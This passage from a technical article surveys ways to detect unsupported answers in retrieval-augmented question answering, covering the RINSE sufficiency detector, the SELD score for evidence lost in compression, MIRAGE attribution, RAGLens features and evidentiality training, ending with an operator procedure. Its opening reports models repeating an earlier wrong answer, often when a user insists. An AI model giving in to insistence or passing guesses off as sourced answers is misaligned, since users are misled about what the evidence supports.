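Three of the four models nearly always corrected their own mistake. Nemotron repeated it 27.5% of the time, and 49.1% when the user insisted. Insistence instead made gpt-oss decline more often than agree.

An earlier guess did more damage when the evidence was missing. Gemma declined to answer 383 questions when it had only related text and no guess in the conversation. When the researchers added Gemma's own earlier wrong answer to each question, stated as fact, Gemma repeated it for 160 of them.

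Search agents also often failed to open documents that contained the answer. In a small test with about 25 questions per model, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, but Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a document that settled the question in only 36–46% of runs. Giving them the deciding passage directly raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with giving them an unhelpful passage.

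In 19 of 51 runs with the passage in its prompt from the start, Nemotron still searched until it reached the limit and returned no answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it answered in the required format. Experiments that hide evidence from an agent should therefore count runs with no answer separately, because an agent can fail to finish whether or not it has the evidence.

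## Detecting unsupported answers in a running system

The tests described so far use information that a running system doesn't have. Someone must supply a reference answer to sort answers into right and wrong, or find the deciding sentence before hiding it. When a user asks who designed the Marlow Street library, the operator has only the question, the retrieved passages and the model's answer, and may have a second or two to decide whether to show that answer.

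An operator can still check the passages before the model answers, compare the model's output before and after removing text, or examine the model's internal computations.

### Checking the passages first

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the model to decline to answer when the passages are insufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested 12 open models with this instruction on 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. Individual models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and declined between 0.3% and 29.7% of those with sufficient ones. Larger models were not reliably better. In one family, the models with 0.6 billion, 8 billion and 32 billion parameters answered 53.7%, 61.3% and 48.7% of the questions with insufficient passages, respectively.

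The researchers therefore built RINSE, a separate detector that scores the question and passages before the main model writes anything. It has three components:

- **Coverage.** The software splits the question into short overlapping fragments and finds the best match for each one in the passages. A low score suggests that the passages leave out part of the question.
- **Answer candidates.** A small model picks the best possible answer from each passage and compares it with the option "no answer". To train it, the researchers took passages that stated an answer and swapped the answer sentences for equally long text on the same topic.
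- **Joint reading.** Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, reads the question together with the five most relevant passages. It writes no answer. Instead, the software checks whether the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient passages produced in the training data.

RINSE adds the three results with equal weight. If $h_r$ is the raw score from component $r$ for a question with $n$ passages, the total is

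$$s=\sum_{r}\frac{h_r-c_r(n)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $c_r(n)$ corrects for the tendency of raw scores to rise with the number of passages, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in training. A higher total means the passages are more likely to be sufficient.

The Calder biography shows why one component might not be enough. The answer-candidate component could easily accept "Ines Calder" as the architect's name, but the coverage component is more likely to detect that no passage mentions the Marlow Street library. Results on *NeoQA*, which uses invented news events, fit this explanation. After the researchers removed articles that a question needed, the remaining ones still contained plausible answers, and the answer-candidate component did no better than chance. The coverage component alone did better there than all three together.

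### Six tests with pairs of passages

Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs of cases, one sufficient and one insufficient. The score is the share of pairs in which the detector rated the sufficient case higher, with ties counting as half, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table compares RINSE with the relevance judge from Self-RAG, the strongest earlier method, and with GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model using Joren and colleagues' published rating instructions.

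| Dataset | How the insufficient case differs | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A related question that the passage can't answer | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| IIRC | Another question on the same article, with its own passages | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| *NeoQA* | Needed articles missing | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| HotpotQA | A supporting passage replaced | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
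| MuSiQue | Supporting passages replaced | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| New Wikipedia articles | A related question that the passage can't answer | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

Some of these scores overstate how well the detector judges sufficiency, because the two sides of a pair can also differ in other ways. In IIRC, choosing the side with more passages scores 0.891. On pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE's score fell from 0.926 to 0.773, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's. In HotpotQA, the replacement passages shared so few words with the question that counting shared words scored 0.941. On pairs where that count was tied, RINSE scored 0.776.

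The most useful check for detecting guesses used 1,796 MuSiQue pairs in which both sides contained the answer string. The insufficient side of each pair is like the Calder biography. RINSE scored 0.835 on these pairs, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.730.

RINSE also did well on passages from real retrievers, averaging 0.813 on 3,149 pairs. When the researchers lengthened the passage lists by adding the same 20 passages to both sides of every pair, the average over the six datasets fell from 0.847 to 0.804, with the largest drop on IIRC.

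GPT-6 Luna only labelled each set of passages as sufficient or insufficient. If it ranked a pair correctly, both labels were right, and if the two tied, exactly one was right. Its pair score therefore equals its share of correct labels, about 78%. RINSE's 0.837 doesn't mean that it would label 84% of cases correctly, because ranking two versions of a similar case is easier than judging one case alone.

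### Using the detector as a gate

A running system has only one set of passages for each question, so it needs a cut-off score below which the model doesn't answer. Chen and colleagues set a cut-off using their training data and placed RINSE in front of the same 12 models. On average, the models then answered 51.1% of the questions with insufficient passages, down from 63.6%. They also answered fewer of the questions with sufficient passages, 78.3% instead of 86.1%.

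So the gate stopped about a fifth of the unsupported answers and an eleventh of the others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often retrieval fails. Suppose the passages are sufficient for 800 of every 1,000 questions, and the gate works as well as it did in the test. It would block 25 answers to questions with insufficient passages, but also 62 answers to questions with sufficient ones. The share of answers given without sufficient passages would fall only from 15.6% to 14.0%.

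Given these figures, a low score is a better reason to search again than to refuse to answer, because a false alarm then delays the answer instead of withholding it. RINSE is fast enough for this. It took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, although the slowest 5% of cases took more than 600 milliseconds. The gate also cut the time the models spent generating answers by 13.3%.

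Even a perfect passage check would miss guesses that the model makes when the deciding sentence is among the passages.

### When shortened passages lose the evidence

Many systems shorten retrieved passages before the model reads them, to save time and money. Shortening may remove the line from the council minutes while the model still answers "Calder", so an operator who compares the answers from before and after shortening will see no difference.

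*SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) calls this *silent evidence loss*. It occurs when the shortened text lacks some of the evidence in the original, but the model gives the same complete answer with both. The answer doesn't have to be correct. The shortened text may also still be sufficient, since another sentence may state the same fact.

Losing evidence matters even if the answer stays the same, because another model may use the shortened text later. In the researchers' example, a US travel guide includes a sentence telling visitors to drive on the right. After shortening removes that sentence, one model still answers "the right", but a second model given the shortened guide answers "the left". The researchers tested ten pairings of models from different families. In six pairings, removing an evidence sentence that hadn't affected the first model's answer changed the second model's answer more often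 than a control deletion did. The removal clearly lowered the second model's F1 in only one pairing.

To find out how common such losses are, the researchers deleted an evidence sentence and, separately, an equally long sentence that was not evidence. In their early data, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63–78% of cases. They also used MuSiQue questions with two sets of passages, one labeled answerable and the other unanswerable. When a model answered a question correctly with the answerable set, it gave the same answer with the unanswerable set 18.3–22.4% of the time.

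Neither range measures how often the model guesses. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence when it was there, and many of the unchanged answers in the deletion test may have been wrong before the deletion too. Some MuSiQue questions labeled unanswerable may also be answerable, since the dataset's creators agreed with the official labels in only 45 of the 50 cases they checked.

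Memory explains few of the unchanged answers. In 751 cases, the model gave the same answer even though the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of the person or thing that linked the two facts. The models could answer the question correctly without any passages in only 87 of these cases.

### The score, with a vocabulary of four words

Before a language model writes the first token of its answer, it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The detector, also called SELD, compares these scores for the original and the shortened text. If $z_{\text{full}}$ and $z_{\text{short}}$ are the two lists of scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, then

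$$\mathrm{SELD}=1-\rho(z_{\text{full}},z_{\text{short}})$$

The result is 0 if the two lists have exactly the same pattern, and it grows as the patterns diverge.

Suppose a model's whole vocabulary is four words, and it gives them these invented scores when asked who designed the library.

| Possible next word | Full passages | Deciding sentence deleted | Control sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
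| Calder | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Smith | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Pell | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| unknown | −3 | −1 | −2 |

The model answers "Calder" every time. Without the deciding sentence, however, "unknown" rises from last place to second.

Each column averages zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. For the deciding sentence,

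$$\rho=\frac{6\cdot 6+(-1)(-3)+(-2)(-2)+(-3)(-1)}{\sqrt{50\cdot 50}}=\frac{46}{50}=0.92$$

so SELD is 0.08. For the control, the correlation is $41/\sqrt{50\cdot 34}\approx 0.994$, and SELD is about 0.006. The score correctly singles out the loss of the deciding sentence.

A check for a drop in the answer's probability would flag the deletion of the control sentence instead of the deciding sentence. Converted to probabilities, the scores put "Calder" at 99.86% both with the full passages and without the deciding sentence. Without the control sentence, the probability falls slightly, to 99.57%.

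Correlation avoids this problem because it ignores a uniform change in confidence and gives unlikely tokens as much influence as likely ones. Leaving out the 1,000 most likely tokens hardly changed the results in the researchers' tests, so the useful signal was mostly in tokens that the model would almost never have written.

### How well SELD works

The main test used 2,414 multi-hop questions and four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Lei and Liu deleted a sentence marked as evidence and, separately, another sentence of the same length from the same paragraph. They counted how often each check gave the evidence deletion the higher score. The table covers only cases in which neither deletion changed the answer, so comparing answers would score 50%, the same as guessing.

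| Check | Picked the evidence deletion |
|---|---|
| SELD | 82.7% |
| Relevance of the deleted sentence to the question, rated by a small model | 75.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of the next token and mostly reflects the likeliest ones | 70.3% |
| Drop in the probability of the original answer | 53.9% |

The relevance check performs better than the two methods that use the answering model's output, but 7 points worse than SELD. It uses only the question and the deleted sentence, so it also works with commercial models whose scores the operator can't see.

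SELD also worked on text from a real compression tool. The researchers took text that the tool had cut to half its length and removed either evidence words or the same number of other words. SELD gave the version missing evidence words the higher score 83.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Results were weaker when a model gave the same correct answer from an unanswerable MuSiQue context, which is the case of most interest here. SELD scored the unanswerable context above a matched control in 67.2% of cases (50.0–78.1% across the four models), while Jensen–Shannon divergence did so in 58.1% on average. These cases involved only 141 different questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

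An operator would also lack the matched control that makes these tests fair. When Lei and Liu compared ordinary outputs that came from the same compression tool but kept different content, SELD and both rival detectors were close to guessing. The detectors did better with a tool that keeps or drops whole sentences. With that tool, SELD separated outputs that had kept nearly all the evidence from outputs that had lost nearly all of it, with an AUC between 0.62 and 0.94. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

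SELD needs the original text and the model's scores for its whole vocabulary, so it usually requires a model that the operator hosts. With the smallest of the four models, it took about 50 milliseconds, including processing the original text. It complements a comparison of answers, which is much better at detecting when shortening the text has made the model lose a correct answer.

SELD can't replace a check on the passages, because it detects the loss of evidence only if the full text contained that evidence. If the retriever returned only the Calder biography, the full text never contained the deciding sentence, and a low score would not indicate whether the answer has support.

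### Tracing an answer to a document

Another way to look for unsupported answers is to trace each part of the answer to the text that influenced it. MIRAGE, an early method described by Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, does this in two steps. It first finds the words in the answer that depend on the passages. For each word position $i$, it compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token $w$ with and without the passages:

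$$m_i=\sum_w P_i(w\mid\text{passages})\,\log\frac{P_i(w\mid\text{passages})}{P_i(w\mid\text{no passages})}$$

If the passages make no difference, $m_i$ is 0. For words with a high $m_i$, the software calculates how sensitive the model's choice was to each word in the passages and cites the documents that contain the most influential words.

In one example, someone asked how a library book's bar code sets off the alarm. The model answered, in part, that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. One retrieved document explained how to stop a security alarm set off by accident. The model cited that document, and so did a separate program that checks whether a text supports a claim. MIRAGE cited nothing, because the document had not noticeably influenced the sentence.

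On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE matched human judgements about which documents supported an answer 83.4% of the time without any tuning. A much larger support-checking model, which also needed machine translation, matched them 84.2% of the time. The tests only covered models with up to 7 billion parameters.

However, influence is not the same as support. Suppose the biography raises the probability of "Calder" from 1% to 60%. If we treat all other words as one group, $m_i$ is

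$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.01}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.99}\approx 2.1$$

MIRAGE would probably mark "Calder" as dependent on the passages and cite the biography, so an operator still has to check whether the cited document states the fact.

### Internal signs of an invented detail

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGLens, which checks for signs that a model is adding something its sources don't contain. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal state into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise.

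The software records the highest level each feature reaches while the model processes an answer. It keeps the 1,000 features that best distinguish faithful from unfaithful answers in a set of labelled examples and combines them into a single score.

One feature in Llama 3.1 8B tended to become active just before the model gave a number or date that the source didn't contain. For instance, when a source didn't give someone's age, the feature was active on the words "at the age of". In a case study, the model wrote "25" when the researchers switched the feature off and "an unspecified age" when they turned it up. This suggests that the model had some internal signal that the detail was missing, but two or three examples are too few to tell how general the effect is.

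On two sets of answers with human labels, RAGLens reached an AUC of 0.84–0.90, compared with 0.75–0.85 for the best earlier method in each test. It can run on a different model from the one that wrote the answer, so an operator who uses a commercial model can pass the finished answer and its sources through an open model and examine the open model's features.

The main difficulty is getting labelled data that resembles the operator's own. With Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on a varied dataset of summaries, question answering and descriptions of data scored 0.80 and 0.76 on two other datasets. A detector trained on one of those two, which contains only summaries, scored 0.53 on the varied dataset, barely better than guessing.

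Human annotators labelled an answer unfaithful if it contradicted its source or added details the source didn't support. A correct guess like "Calder" would count as unfaithful if the annotator noticed that the source didn't state it. Xiong and colleagues didn't report separate results for correct guesses, so their AUC may not apply to them.

They also tried warning the model and asking it to revise its answer. Human annotators found unfaithful content in 71% of 45 original answers. This fell only to 62% when the warning covered the answer as a whole and to 56% when it pointed to the suspect words, so asking for a revision isn't enough on its own.

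### Training a model to recognise evidence

A developer who trains the answering model can teach it to judge evidence directly, but not by rewarding correct answers alone. That also rewards good guesses, and Chen and colleagues point out that it teaches a model which questions it can answer from memory, whatever the passages contain.

Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, trained a model to write the answer and also predict whether each passage supports it. Most datasets don't mark which passages are evidence, so the researchers had to produce those labels themselves:

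1. They gave an existing model ten passages and removed each one in turn. If the answer became wrong only when a particular passage was missing, that passage counted as evidence. If the answer became right only when it was missing, the passage counted as misleading.
2. They combined these labels with passages that people had marked, and used both to train a second model. Given a question, the correct answer and a passage, this model judged whether the passage supported the answer.
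3. They used the second model to label all the passages in the training data.
4. They trained the answering model to minimise $L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda L_{\text{evidence}}$. The first term measures errors in the answer, the second measures errors in the evidence predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second one counts.

Labelling passages by removing them whole can wrongly count one like the biography as evidence, because it prompts the correct guess. The passages marked by people help correct this. In a manual check, 95% of the passages that the second model labelled as evidence supported the answer. Of the passages that contained the answer string but that the model labelled as not evidence, 96% did not support the answer.

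Accuracy rose modestly, from 48.3% to 49.8% exact match on Natural Questions and from 67.2% to 67.8% on TriviaQA. As with better retrieval, accuracy may understate the benefit. The researchers also examined 192 claims on which the new and old models disagreed and had focused on different passages. The new model had focused on the more relevant passage in 43% of cases and the old one in 14%. The old model was sometimes right even when it had focused on the less relevant passage.

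The answering model's evidence predictions are also available in a running system, where no one knows the correct answer. An operator could treat an answer as suspect when the model predicts that none of the retrieved passages supports it.

### A procedure for operators

The procedure below combines these checks with the earlier tests. No study described here has tested the whole combination, so an operator should measure how well it works on real questions.

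**On a sample, before launch and after every major change:**

1. Collect about 300 real questions with their passages and answers. Two people should mark the deciding sentence for each question, or record that there isn't one. If 20% of the answers turn out to lack support, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way.
2. Ask every question closed-book. Where there is a deciding sentence, also hide it and run a control deletion. This estimates how many answers depend on the evidence.
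3. Try one or more sufficiency checks on the sample, such as a small detector or a strong model acting as a rater. Choose the cut-off by counting both the unsupported answers it catches and the supported ones it would hold back.
4. If the system shortens passages, count how many deciding sentences survive.

**On every answer:**

1. Run the sufficiency check before the model answers. If the score is low, search again.
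2. Require the model to quote the sentence or sentences that state the answer, and use software to confirm that the quotation appears in the passages.
3. Give a second model only the question, the answer and the quotation, along with the title of the document. Ask whether the quotation states the answer to that exact question. Leaving out the rest of the passage removes most of the nearby text that could make a guess look supported.
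4. If the system shortens passages and the operator hosts the model, use SELD to choose answers for a closer look, not to block them.

When an answer is probably right but unsupported, the system should first search again for the missing fact, leaving out the guessed name so that the results aren't mostly pages about Calder.

If the second search fails, the system can still share what it found, as long as it labels the guess. For example, it could write, "I couldn't find a source that names the library's architect. Ines Calder designed the town hall, the baths and two schools, so she may have designed the library too." It can then cite the biography for the town hall, baths and schools, but not for the guess about the library. For a question about a drug dose or a legal deadline, the system should leave out the guess and refer the user to someone who can check.

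The operator should record the answer as unsupported even if it later proves correct. Otherwise, the next person to tune the retriever or the prompt may choose the version that guesses best.
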